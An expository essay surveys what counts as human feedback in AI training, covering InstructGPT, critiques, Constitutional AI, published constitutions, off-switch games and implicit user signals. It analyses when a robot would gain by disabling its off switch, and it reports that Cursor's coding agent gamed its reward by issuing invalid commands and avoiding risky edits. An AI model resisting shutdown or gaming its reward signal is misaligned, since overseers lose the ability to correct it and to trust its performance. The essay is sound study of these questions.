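*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. Despite the title, the process begins with demonstrations.

| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied | Feedback in the narrow sense? |
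|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 | Written examples of good answers | No |
| Reward model | About 33,000 | Rankings of four to nine model answers per prompt | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 | No judgements; the reward model scored the answers | No |

In the first stage, the model learned to imitate the contractors' answers. Many of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, but the contractors demonstrated how to answer the prompts rather than responding to what those versions had written. In the second stage, the contractors judged the model's own answers, mostly from versions that had been through only the first stage.

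Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors which of two models' answers they preferred. The version with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) won 73.4% of the time against a same-sized model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, so the last two stages made a large difference. It won 85% of the time against the original GPT-3, and 71% against GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt.

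The demonstrations also mattered. The model trained on them alone did better than GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the worked examples. It also beat two versions of GPT-3 that the researchers had fine-tuned on about a million examples each from public collections of language tasks. Those versions won 26.8% and 29.8% of the time against it. The test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, which probably helped. These figures don't exactly separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the rankings, because reinforcement learning started from the supervised model and most of the rankings were of its answers.

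The demonstrations also set the reference level for scoring the model's answers, though they weren't feedback on those answers. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so Ouyang and colleagues could shift the scores until the contractors' own answers averaged zero. A positive score then meant that the reward model rated an answer above a typical human-written one.

The paper's summary uses "human feedback" in both senses. It uses the broad sense when it describes the whole process as "fine-tuning with human feedback" and lists the demonstrations as the first step. The phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" refers only to the later step that uses the rankings. A reader who takes the title in the narrow sense will assume that people corrected the model throughout, and will overlook the demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

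Researchers now usually call the first stage supervised fine-tuning (SFT), as Ouyang and colleagues did. In 2025, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* called it the dominant way to learn from expert demonstrations and described it as imitation. Sun and van der Schaar associate RLHF with preference annotation. The name "supervised fine-tuning" describes only the training method, which works the same way whether a person or another model wrote the examples. Examples written by a model wouldn't be human feedback in either sense.

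## Instructions, critiques and written principles

Most of the signals discussed so far have a fixed form, such as a key press, a choice between two clips or a recorded path. Words can serve the same purpose as any of them. "The second clip was better" is a comparison, "seven out of ten" is a rating, and a recipe is close to a demonstration. Whether a person's words count as feedback therefore depends on what they are used for. People who train AI systems mostly use words to set a task beforehand, comment on something the system did, or state a general rule.

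### Setting a task and commenting on a run

Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish using language to set a task from using it to give feedback. They write that much research on language in reinforcement learning trains policies to follow instructions and involves no interaction with a person. Their survey covers work in which language is "used as feedback, not for task definition", meaning remarks about a behaviour or policy that the person has observed. A chatbot user can do both in one exchange, defining a task by asking a question and giving feedback by complaining about the answer.

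For "keep off the rug", this distinction gives the same results as the narrow sense. The words define a task before the first run and are feedback after the robot has crossed the rug. While the robot is moving, whether they are feedback depends on where it is heading. If it has turned towards the rug, the words are feedback on that turn, as pushing the robot aside would be. If it is still in the kitchen and the owner has only just remembered the rug, the words define the task.

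The phrase "used as" is harder to apply, because engineers can use the same remark in several ways. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a program that classifies a remark as positive or negative and uses the result to infer things about the reward function. It might infer from the owner's complaint that crossing was bad, but not that the rug was the reason. In other projects, a language model writes the reward function as Python code, then revises it using people's comments on the resulting behaviour. For the tray robot, the revision could add the five-point penalty for touching the rug that nobody knew to include. Engineers could also add the owner's sentence to the instructions that the robot receives before every run. The same words would then be feedback on one run and a task definition for the next. It makes more sense to classify the remark by what prompted it, since the owner did the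 same thing in every case.

*A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) includes instructions that people wrote beforehand in its chapter on human feedback, although it notes that these people take no part in the learning process. Its examples include an agent that earned extra reward for completing written instructions in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and a navigation program that follows driving directions from Google Maps. The Montezuma instructions at least express what somebody wanted the agent to do, but the driving directions are mostly information about roads, so even the BASALT footnote covers them only loosely.

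### What the owner could have said instead

An instruction can also be evidence of what its speaker wants. In the earlier calculation based on the formula from Jeon and colleagues, "keep off the rug" did not mean "stand still", because an owner who wanted that would more often have said "stay". This kind of interpretation is called pragmatic reasoning.

Jeon and colleagues' model of language is equivalent to one from cognitive science, the rational speech acts model. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, describe that model in three steps:

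1. A literal listener keeps every possibility that fits the words.
2. A speaker tends to pick the words that would lead the literal listener to the right possibility.
3. A pragmatic listener hears the words and works out what such a speaker probably meant.

Suppose the owner wants the robot either to go around the rug or to stay in the kitchen, and can say either "keep off the rug" or "stay". A literal listener takes "stay" to mean staying, but "keep off the rug" fits both wishes, so the listener gives each wish a probability of 0.50. An owner who wants the robot to go around can only say "keep off the rug". An owner who wants it to stay can say either, but "stay" is twice as likely to be understood, so they say "keep off the rug" only one time in three. A pragmatic listener who hears "keep off the rug" therefore gives going around a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. With a more careful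 speaker (β = 3), the probability is 0.90.

The inference depends on how accurately the listener understands the speaker. An owner who shouts in alarm has not compared possible sentences, and Sumers and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the safest course is to assume people are not trying to teach. The inference also depends on which alternatives the listener thinks the speaker had. The earlier calculation put the robot's belief that it should avoid the rug at 0.77 both before and after a crossing, because it assumed the same three sentences each time. But an owner who has just watched a crossing could also have said nothing. If the only options are to say "keep off the rug" or to stay silent, and silence means "carry on like that", the belief rises to 0.82 with the same rewards. Before the first run, the owner doesn't know what behavior silence would allow. So a robot can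 learn more from an instruction if it takes into account what prompted it.

Jeon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the choice between kinds of signal. An owner who speaks when they could have hit the off switch also reveals something by that choice, perhaps that a crossing is annoying but not a disaster.

### Instructions and descriptions

"Go by the window" is an instruction, while "the rug is worth more than the drinks" describes what the owner cares about. Sumers and colleagues asked when a helpful speaker would use each kind of sentence, using a mushroom-picking task. There were nine kinds of mushroom, each worth the sum of the values of its features, such as its colour and whether it had spots. Each patch contained three kinds. An instruction named one kind to pick, and if the patch didn't contain it, the listener chose at random. A description gave the value of one feature,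 such as −2 for blue.

The researchers assumed that speakers care about the rewards the listener will collect over *H* patches, of which the speaker can see only the first:

usefulness = (1/*H*) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/*H*) × average reward in other patches

When the horizon *H* is 1, only the visible patch counts, but when it is 4, the unseen patches make up three quarters of the total. In simulations, instructions did better when *H* was 1, and descriptions did better as *H* grew. A simulated speaker with a distant horizon described the value of green because it mattered most in other patches, even though it made no difference in the visible one.

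The researchers then recruited 119 people online to act as guides and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, which gave 2,772 pieces of advice. Each tourist would visit one patch that the guide could see and zero, one or three that nobody could see yet. Guides chose from a menu of nine instructions and 16 descriptions and never learned how the tourists did. Of the 99 guides, 96 used both kinds of advice. They preferred instructions for tourists who would visit a single patch and descriptions for the others.

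Programs then estimated the mushrooms' values from the advice. A program that took the advice literally earned an average of 0.79 in future patches. One that modeled why the guide had chosen those words, and estimated how far ahead the guide was thinking, earned 0.94. Advice also helped programs that went on to learn by trial and error. Over 25 choices, a program without advice earned 12.14 points less than a perfect picker would have. Taking the advice literally reduced this gap to 10.23, and pragmatic reasoning by a program that was given the number of patches the tourist would visit reduced it to 9.42.

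In theory, a speaker who cares only about the listener's rewards should sometimes exaggerate and say that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1, but the guides regularly chose the true value. They also picked from menus of options whose meanings everyone knew, so the experiment leaves out the difficulty of interpreting free speech.

None of the advice was feedback in the narrow sense, because the tourists received it before they had picked anything. But the guides did adapt what they said to how independently the tourist would have to act, so adapting a message to the learner is not the same as responding to what the learner did. Kaufmann and colleagues discuss this study under language feedback, even though their own rule excludes task definition.

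### Why a critique can be worth more than a score

Unlike a score, a critique in words can identify what was wrong with an output. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) works out how much this extra information can help. In its setting, an agent acts, receives a comment and never sees its reward. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses about the task and discards those inconsistent with the comments. In the tray example, "you made the rug wet" is evidence against the hypothesis that the owner cares only about speed.

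The researchers measure difficulty with a quantity they call the transfer eluder dimension. Roughly, it is the largest number of actions the agent might try and still mispredict the reward for the next one. They calculate it for an agent that must find a hidden solution with *L* steps and *S* possibilities at each step. The last column below gives the value of each expression for ten steps with five possibilities each, leaving out constant factors.

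| Comment after each attempt | Difficulty grows with | Ten steps, five possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | *S* to the power *L* | 9,765,625 |
| Which step is the first mistake | *S* × *L* | 50 |
| The first mistake and its correction | *L* | 10 |
| The whole correct solution | Nothing | 1 |

An agent told where its first mistake is can fix one step at a time, while an agent told only that its answer is wrong has to search through complete solutions. Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from comments is no harder by this measure than learning from rewards, if the comments at least distinguish hypotheses that predict different rewards.

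They call all four comments feedback, including the correct solution, which they label a demonstration. But the agent would receive the same solution whatever it had tried, so the solution isn't feedback in the narrow sense. The other three comments are, because they depend on the attempt. The solution still helps most here, so being feedback in the narrow sense doesn't make a signal more informative.

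Their guarantee requires comments to be unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis fits them at least as well as any other, on average. People may not meet this condition. A thirsty owner who complains about slowness after every run, but minds the rug far more, would lead the agent to the wrong hypothesis. A practical version of the algorithm did better on Battleship and Minesweeper than a language model that reasoned its way to one move at a time. The algorithm used a language model to generate the hypotheses, and Xu and colleagues caution that some models may not do this well.

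### Training on critiques

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained a model's weights on critiques. The model answered a question, received a critique and tried again. Rewarding both attempts mostly taught it to use critiques, but people usually want a good first answer, before there is any critique. The researchers tried two ways of improving the first attempt.

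In self-distillation, the model learns to give its revised answer immediately:

θ ← θ + α [*R*(*y*₁) − average *R*(*y*₀)] ∇ log π(*y*₁ | *x*₀)

Here *x*₀ is the question without the critique, *y*₀ is a first attempt, *y*₁ is the answer written after the critique, and *R* is a score. The update resembles COACH's, with a calculated score replacing the trainer's signal. If 30% of first attempts are right, a correct revision gets a weight of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and a wrong one gets −0.3. The update subtracts the average score of first attempts rather than revisions because, if critiques led to a correct answer every time, subtracting the revisions' average would make each weight 1 − 1 = 0 and the model would learn nothing.

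In feedback modelling, the model learns to predict the critique, in addition to ordinary training on scores. The table gives first-attempt results as proportions correct for puzzles and maths, and as marks out of ten for story writing.

| Task | Before training | Scores only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
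| Shortest Path (route puzzles) | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| LitBench (story writing) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Critiques helped a lot with the puzzles but only a little with maths. Self-distillation did worse when Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct.

The critiques were feedback in the narrow sense, because they were about the model's own answers, but a larger language model, Qwen3, wrote them rather than people. Song and colleagues point out that users constantly criticise chatbots' answers, which is a good reason to study such training. But users' comments are probably shorter and less reliable than Qwen3's, so gains from human critiques could be smaller.

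Self-distillation also changes the kind of signal the model learns from, because the critique prompts a better answer and the model learns from that answer, much as it would from a demonstration. Of the two methods, only feedback modelling trains the model to reproduce the words of the critique.

### Feedback that changes only the memory

Feedback can affect a model's answers without changing its weights (its adjustable numbers). If a user replies "shorter, please", the next answer may be shorter. The effect normally ends with the conversation, but developers can save a lesson from it for the system to look up later.

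Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested such a store, a product of their own company. Two language models played bank agents and spoke with simulated customers about 97 tasks, with four attempts at each. They could search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, a program checked whether the bank's database was in the right state. In one condition, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. It then wrote a short rule for such situations, which it could look up in later conversations.

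For the model Mistral Large, the average success rate was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% with verdicts and 17.0% with corrections. Corrections raised the rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8% to 39.7%. The main limitation is that each task came up four times, so the experiment shows that agents can learn from feedback on recurring situations, but not whether the lessons help with new kinds of task. The verdicts were also always right, and Tablan and colleagues admit that real feedback is sometimes wrong.

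Information can count as feedback without changing a model's weights. The weak condition from ordinary usage requires only that someone could use the information to correct the performance. The stored rules also meet a stronger condition, because an agent that consults its memory before acting has a different policy once the memory changes. Feedback on what Wiener called "whole policies of behavior" can therefore happen with the weights frozen.

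The models were also tested with each other's stored rules. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time with Claude's rules, compared with 17.0% while building up its own. Claude's success rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's rules. Claude's rules came from comments on Claude's own mistakes, so for Mistral they were general instructions rather than feedback in the narrow sense.

### Principles that people write and an AI applies

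Developers can also start with general rules. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 short principles and had a model apply them in two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers started with a model that people had trained only to be helpful. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, of which people had written 42,496 and a model had generated the rest. The helpful model answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers then trained a new model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. For large models, asking for a rewrite without a critique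 worked about as well.

In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt. The researchers gave both to a feedback model along with a principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probability it assigned to each answer, such as 70% for the first, became the training label. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on these and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

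People who compared the finished models judged the new ones less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The test somewhat favoured the new method because the researchers told these judges to prefer answers that engaged with the question over equally harmless evasive ones. The older human labels had tended to reward evasion.

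Bai and colleagues called their method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and the narrow sense of human feedback supports that name. People wrote the principles, but they did so before the model produced the answers. The only judgments about particular answers were the feedback model's choices. The method therefore combined human guidance with feedback on outputs, but neither was human feedback in the narrow sense.

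In the broad sense, the principles are human feedback because they contain information about what the designers wanted. There is also a good argument that the AI's role differs less from RLHF than it seems, because, as Bai and colleagues observe, the reward in RLHF already comes from an AI model rather than directly from people. But an RLHF reward model generalises from thousands of human judgements of particular answers, whereas the feedback model relied on a short principle, a few worked examples and whatever it had learned about wise and friendly people from its training text. If it misapplied the principle, there was no human label on that pair of answers to correct the mistake.

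Some of the human input was feedback even in the narrow sense, most obviously the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. Some overtrained models scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", so the researchers tried rewriting the principles to discourage harsh answers, which seemed to help. This rewriting was also human feedback, because the researchers were responding to the models' behavior, but it reached the models through a general rule. "Human-written principles with AI feedback" describes the harmlessness training better than either label alone, although it leaves out these revisions.

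### Published constitutions

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude. The previous one was a list of separate principles, but the new document mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it describes, while keeping a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training. Claude itself uses it to produce conversations, answers, rankings of possible answers and other data that Anthropic can use to train later versions.

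*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) calls itself a detailed description of "Anthropic's intentions" for Claude's values and behaviour. This fits the BASALT footnote almost exactly, since the footnote counts information about the designer's intent as feedback. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, belongs in the same category.

Anthropic treats the constitution as a standard for Claude's behaviour and does not call it "feedback". It says that publishing the constitution lets people see which of Claude's behaviours are intended, so that they can "provide useful feedback". The feedback here is people's comments on how Claude falls short of the standard. Ramaprasad's definition of feedback likewise separates the reference level from information about the gap. Anthropic also asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback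 on drafts of the constitution, but that feedback was about the document, not Claude's behaviour.

Claude's constitution lists several Claude models among its authors, which makes it harder to say that people write the rules and an AI applies them. Anthropic still decides what to publish and treats the constitution as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave, so the document remains evidence of the designers' intent. But an AI may have written some of the wording, and an AI also produces rankings based on it. The term "human feedback" then describes who has authority over the process better than it describes where the data comes from.

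### The BASALT task descriptions

The short English descriptions of the BASALT tasks were also written statements of what the designers wanted. Entrants read them to find out what to build, and the people comparing the finished agents needed them to know what counted as success, but the agents themselves did not have to read them.

For the entrants, the descriptions were task definitions in Kaufmann and colleagues' sense. They were written before any agent existed, so they were not feedback in the narrow sense. Under a literal reading of the footnote, they are human feedback, but an agent could learn from them only indirectly, through something like the labels or rules that an entrant supplied after reading them. If an entrant had given the waterfall description to a language model and had it score clips of the agent, the entrant would have used the description much as Bai and colleagues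 used their principles. The scores would have been AI feedback, although the description would still have been just as informative about the designers' wishes.

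## Signals that nobody meant as feedback

People who write instructions, critiques or principles mean them as messages. But people also reveal what they want without meaning to, as when a robot's owner winces because it rolled over the rug. Jeon and colleagues call such information "leaked". If feedback has to be intentional, leaked information isn't feedback, even if it is useful for training.

### The off switch

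An owner who hits the off switch wants the robot to stop and may not care whether it learns anything. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a robot would let this happen. Their robot is considering an action whose value to the person, *U*, it doesn't know. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, or switch itself off, which is worth zero, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. If the person presses the switch exactly when *U* is negative, waiting is never worse than the other choices, because the robot keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones.

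With the earlier rewards, crossing the rug is worth two points more than halting if the rug is harmless and one point less if the robot should avoid it. If the two cases are equally likely, crossing at once is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average. Waiting for the owner's decision is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 if the owner never errs. An owner who errs as in the earlier formula, with β = 1, allows a harmless crossing 88% of the time and an unwanted one 27% of the time, so waiting is worth 0.75. But if the owner presses the switch half the time regardless of whether the rug is harmless, waiting is worth only 0.25, and the robot does better by disabling the switch.

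The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone only if a press is informative about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a person's press with a lightning strike, which stops the robot whether or not its action was good. They also say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. Certainty removes the incentive too. A robot that was sure the rug was harmless would get 2 points by crossing and 1.76 by waiting for the same fallible owner. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the opposite problem, in which a robot is so uncertain that it always asks first and is too inefficient to be useful.

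Jeon and colleagues treat the press as a comparison between two paths. Pressing stands for the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for the path it was about to complete. Suppose the robot has just set out along A, across the rug, so halting counts as C. An owner who thought the rug harmless would press with probability 0.12, and one who wanted it avoided would press with probability 0.73. The press therefore raises belief in "avoid" from 0.50 to 0.86. That is more than the 0.77 from choosing between clips, because an owner who thought the rug harmless would lose two points by halting the robot and so would rarely do it.

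But the press is evidence only against crossing. If the robot also considers that the owner may want it to stay put, and starts by treating all three possibilities as equally likely, a press raises the probability of "stay put" to 0.51 and of "avoid" to 0.42.

Doing nothing is also an option, so it is informative too. If the owner watches the robot set out and doesn't press, the probability of "avoid" falls to 0.23. That inference is wrong if the owner was actually asleep upstairs. A press can also mislead, for instance if the owner stopped the robot because the phone rang. In both cases, the engineers have wrongly assumed that the owner was making a choice about the rug.

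The press still passes the test for feedback in the narrow sense, since the owner wouldn't have pressed if the robot had gone around the rug. The owner also meant to affect what the robot did next, but only on that run. In Wiener's terms, the owner was regulating a single movement, and only the engineers use the press to teach the robot about rugs.

### The state of the house

A robot may learn something about its owners before anyone has seen it move. Jeon and colleagues imagine a robot that can reach its goal by crossing a carpet or following a paved path. If the carpet is untrodden, people have presumably avoided it, and the robot should too.

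The idea comes from Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, two years before the BASALT proposal, which has the same lead author. Their program assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting in the environment for some time and tends to choose actions that serve her goals. For each possible reward function, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have led to the state the robot finds:

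P(*s*₀ | *r*) = Σ P(past | *r*), over every past that ends in *s*₀

It looks for the reward function that makes the observed state most likely, and combines this with whatever reward function the designers wrote.

For the tray robot, suppose every walk across the rug leaves a footprint, and the owner chooses between A and B on each trip. One trip without a footprint is the same evidence as picking the clip of B over the clip of A, so it raises the robot's belief in "avoid" to 0.77. After five such trips, the belief is above 0.99. If somebody vacuumed the rug this morning and nobody has walked through since, the belief should stay at 0.50. The rug looks the same in all three cases, so the robot needs the rug's history to tell them apart.

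The experiments took place in small grid worlds. In one, the written reward function mentioned only reaching a purple door, and a robot that followed it walked through a vase. Shah and colleagues' robot went around the vase, because it inferred that people who didn't mind breaking the vase would probably have broken it already. In another, the written reward was zero everywhere, but the robot inferred from two apples in a basket near some trees that it should pick apples. Two other methods, which penalised changes to the environment, also spared the vase but never picked an apple.

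The method failed when the vase stood somewhere Alice would never have walked. An intact vase there was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. The robot did better when it wasn't told where Alice had started, because its inference then included pasts in which she could have broken the vase. The assumed length of Alice's past also mattered. When the robot assumed that she had taken 100 steps to collect two apples, it inferred that she didn't much want apples.

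These are proofs of concept that used states the researchers designed and a robot with an exact model of how its world worked. Shah and colleagues also point out that the method wouldn't detect people's preference for oxygen in the atmosphere, because human action didn't put it there.

A clean rug isn't feedback in the narrow sense, because the robot hasn't done anything yet. The owner also wasn't trying to communicate with anyone when they walked around the rug.

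### What people do while using a product

Users seldom press the rating buttons, so companies have a practical reason to learn from their behaviour. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sampled 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant and found only 65 explicit dislikes, or 0.16%. They also found 10,337 repeated questions, 4,773 rephrased ones and 756 "skims", in which the user wrote again within 30 seconds and had spent less than 0.15 seconds per character on the answer. Other actions were harder to interpret. For example, a user who shares an answer may be recommending it or complaining about it.

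Some of these signals are remarks about the previous answer. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 27% of the messages, the user tried again and gave feedback, such as asking for more detail, while only 1.25% expressed praise. The researchers had a model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer based on the user's next message, then used DPO to train it to prefer the rewrite. On four sets of reasoning problems, where simulated users pointed out mistakes without correcting them, average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Filtering out poor data was essential.

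To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages from the real conversations and had a smaller model, Llama, write new answers to fit around them. The users had complained about ChatGPT's answers, but in the training pairs their complaints counted as feedback on Llama's.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found similar data less encouraging. They labelled 108 conversations by hand and found that their automatic detector caught only 36% of the feedback. They then trained two small models on answers from the stronger GPT-4o-mini. In one condition, GPT-4o-mini answered randomly chosen prompts from scratch. In the other, it saw users' complaints and rewrote the answers they had complained about. The table gives results for conversations from the same collection that Jin and colleagues used.

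| Training data | Vicuna, short questions (MT-Bench) | Mistral, short questions (MT-Bench) | Vicuna, harder questions (WildBench) | Mistral, harder questions (WildBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.01 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.74 | 56.16 |
| Rewrites that used complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.38 | 31.80 |

Using the complaints helped with short questions but hurt with harder ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder questions are already clearly specified, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those questions less closely.

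Other signals contain no words. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accept and reject, though programmers who accept a suggestion do so because they want the code, not to grade it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the same approach for Cursor's coding agent. The rewards depend on users' responses, and Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a test against the earlier version, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

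The agent also learned to exploit the signal. The engineers had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions and put off risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers as they read chatbots' answers. Programs that used only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A program that also used mouse and gaze data was right 64% of the time, partly because people spend longer on answers they like.

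The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight small models. Mouse data raised the gain in answer quality from 0.12 to 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, but adding gaze data reduced it to 0.19, apparently because the webcam tracking was noisy. The program could learn to predict preferences from mouse movements only because the workers had also said which answers they preferred.

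### Thanks, silence and missing clicks

A polite user can harm training more than a silent one. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a small language model do 30 tasks a day, mostly online shopping for simulated users, and trained it each night on the attempts that a judge accepted as successes. In one version, the judge was a separate program that read the users' reactions. It mistook users politely giving up for approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to those trained on the true outcomes, but by day 60 it no longer had an advantage over a model that judged its own work.

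Interpreting the user's reaction correctly wasn't always enough to tell whether an attempt had succeeded. In a customer service test, the customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. The judge understood their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Across 97 two-week shopping runs, the final result tended to be lower when a larger share of the accepted attempts were failures (a correlation of −0.81).

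Missing signals are ambiguous too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that a user who doesn't copy an answer hasn't necessarily disliked it, and that some answers are more likely to be copied than others. People copy code more readily than words of sympathy, for example. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that its developers tried many user signals in a chatbot product but ended up using only two to select training data: whether the user continued and whether they gave a thumbs up.

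### Reading behaviour as teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish two kinds of people a robot might watch. A literal person simply pursues their goal, while a pedagogic person chooses the behaviour that best shows the robot what the goal is.

In their example, a robot watches someone cross a park and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, its belief that the grass is forbidden rises from 0.50 to 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would otherwise have walked on it. That certainty is a mistake if the person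 was just walking home.

Milli and Dragan prove that a robot that mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher never does better than a robot that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary person. They call the second kind of robot literal, because it assumes the person isn't teaching. The result follows from their definitions, under which a teacher helps a literal robot at least as much as an ordinary person does, and no robot learns better from an ordinary person than a literal one.

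They tested this on data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which took points away. Some participants knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also receive any points the learner earned. The literal robot did slightly better even with these participants, though the difference could be chance. Part of the reason may be that only 70% of them fitted the model of a teacher better than the literal one. Giving the robot a more accurate model of how people behave didn't help.

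Designers who train on users' behaviour can make the same mistake. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a program that scores a user's next message by keywords, with "thanks" as a positive sign and "incorrect" as a negative one. It also treats a user who carries on without correcting anything as fairly satisfied. The developers rightly call this "weak evidence". If satisfied users always carry on and dissatisfied ones complain only half the time, carrying on raises the probability that a user is satisfied from 0.50 to 0.67, as in the pavement example. Carrying on would be conclusive only if every dissatisfied user complained.

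Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback once they know that models learn from it, and some users already praise models strategically. Liu and colleagues found users praising a model for harmful answers to get more of them. That praise is feedback by any ordinary standard, since it concerns the model's behaviour and the user means to influence it. But it is poor evidence of what the designers want, so intending a signal as feedback doesn't make it reliable.

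### Whether "feedback" adds anything to "evidence"

Like the wince, these signals count as feedback because they depend on the system's behaviour. Whether anyone meant them as feedback is a separate question that affects how to interpret them.

Calling the off switch, accepted code and repeated questions "feedback" is informative because it marks them as responses to the system, which the system can change without doing its job any better. Cursor's agent did this when it stopped writing risky code. The word "evidence" doesn't point to that risk. But "feedback" also suggests that somebody has given a verdict, which is how a program comes to count a customer's thanks as a success. "Evidence" is the better word for deciding what a signal shows, because it prompts people to ask what else could have produced the signal.

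Calling the untrodden carpet "feedback" adds nothing except the old worry that the broad sense of the word covers almost everything. This changes once the robot moves in. A robot that avoids the carpet because it is clean helps to keep it clean. If it doesn't account for this, it will find the carpet untrodden every morning and become more confident that people avoid it. Engineers would rightly call this a feedback loop, because the robot's behaviour partly determines the state of the carpet, although no person has given any feedback.

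## What the definition changes in building and comparing methods

An engineer who counts demonstrations, comparisons and untrodden carpets as evidence about the same reward function can ask which of them to collect next. That question is harder to ask under the narrow definition, which treats demonstrations as part of an earlier training stage rather than as feedback. The narrow definition still allows demonstrations and comparisons to be combined, as OpenAI's researchers did for InstructGPT. But they fixed the order themselves, whereas a program that estimates how much each signal is likely to reveal can choose the order.

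### Choosing what to ask for

Jeon and colleagues tested a program that chose which type of feedback to request. In each of ten rounds, it asked a simulated person for either a demonstration or a comparison, whichever it expected to rule out more of the remaining reward functions. The program learned in four small grid worlds and was tested in four others. In all of them, the reward depended on the colours of the squares. The researchers averaged the results over 50 true reward functions.

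Demonstrations ruled out many reward functions in the first rounds but few after that. Comparisons ruled them out more slowly but became the better choice in later rounds. With both available, the program lost less reward in the test worlds than with demonstrations alone, and it needed fewer rounds than with comparisons alone. This is probably because one demonstration gives as much information as many comparisons but can't distinguish between reward functions that agree on the best path, and those are likely to be the ones left in the later rounds.

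The simulated person never made mistakes, and a demonstration and a comparison each used one round, although a demonstration would take a real person longer. Jeon and colleagues write that such differences are easy to add to the calculation, and adding them would presumably make the switch to comparisons happen earlier. Their selection rule scored a comparison by the worse of its two possible answers and a demonstration by its average result, which slightly favoured demonstrations.

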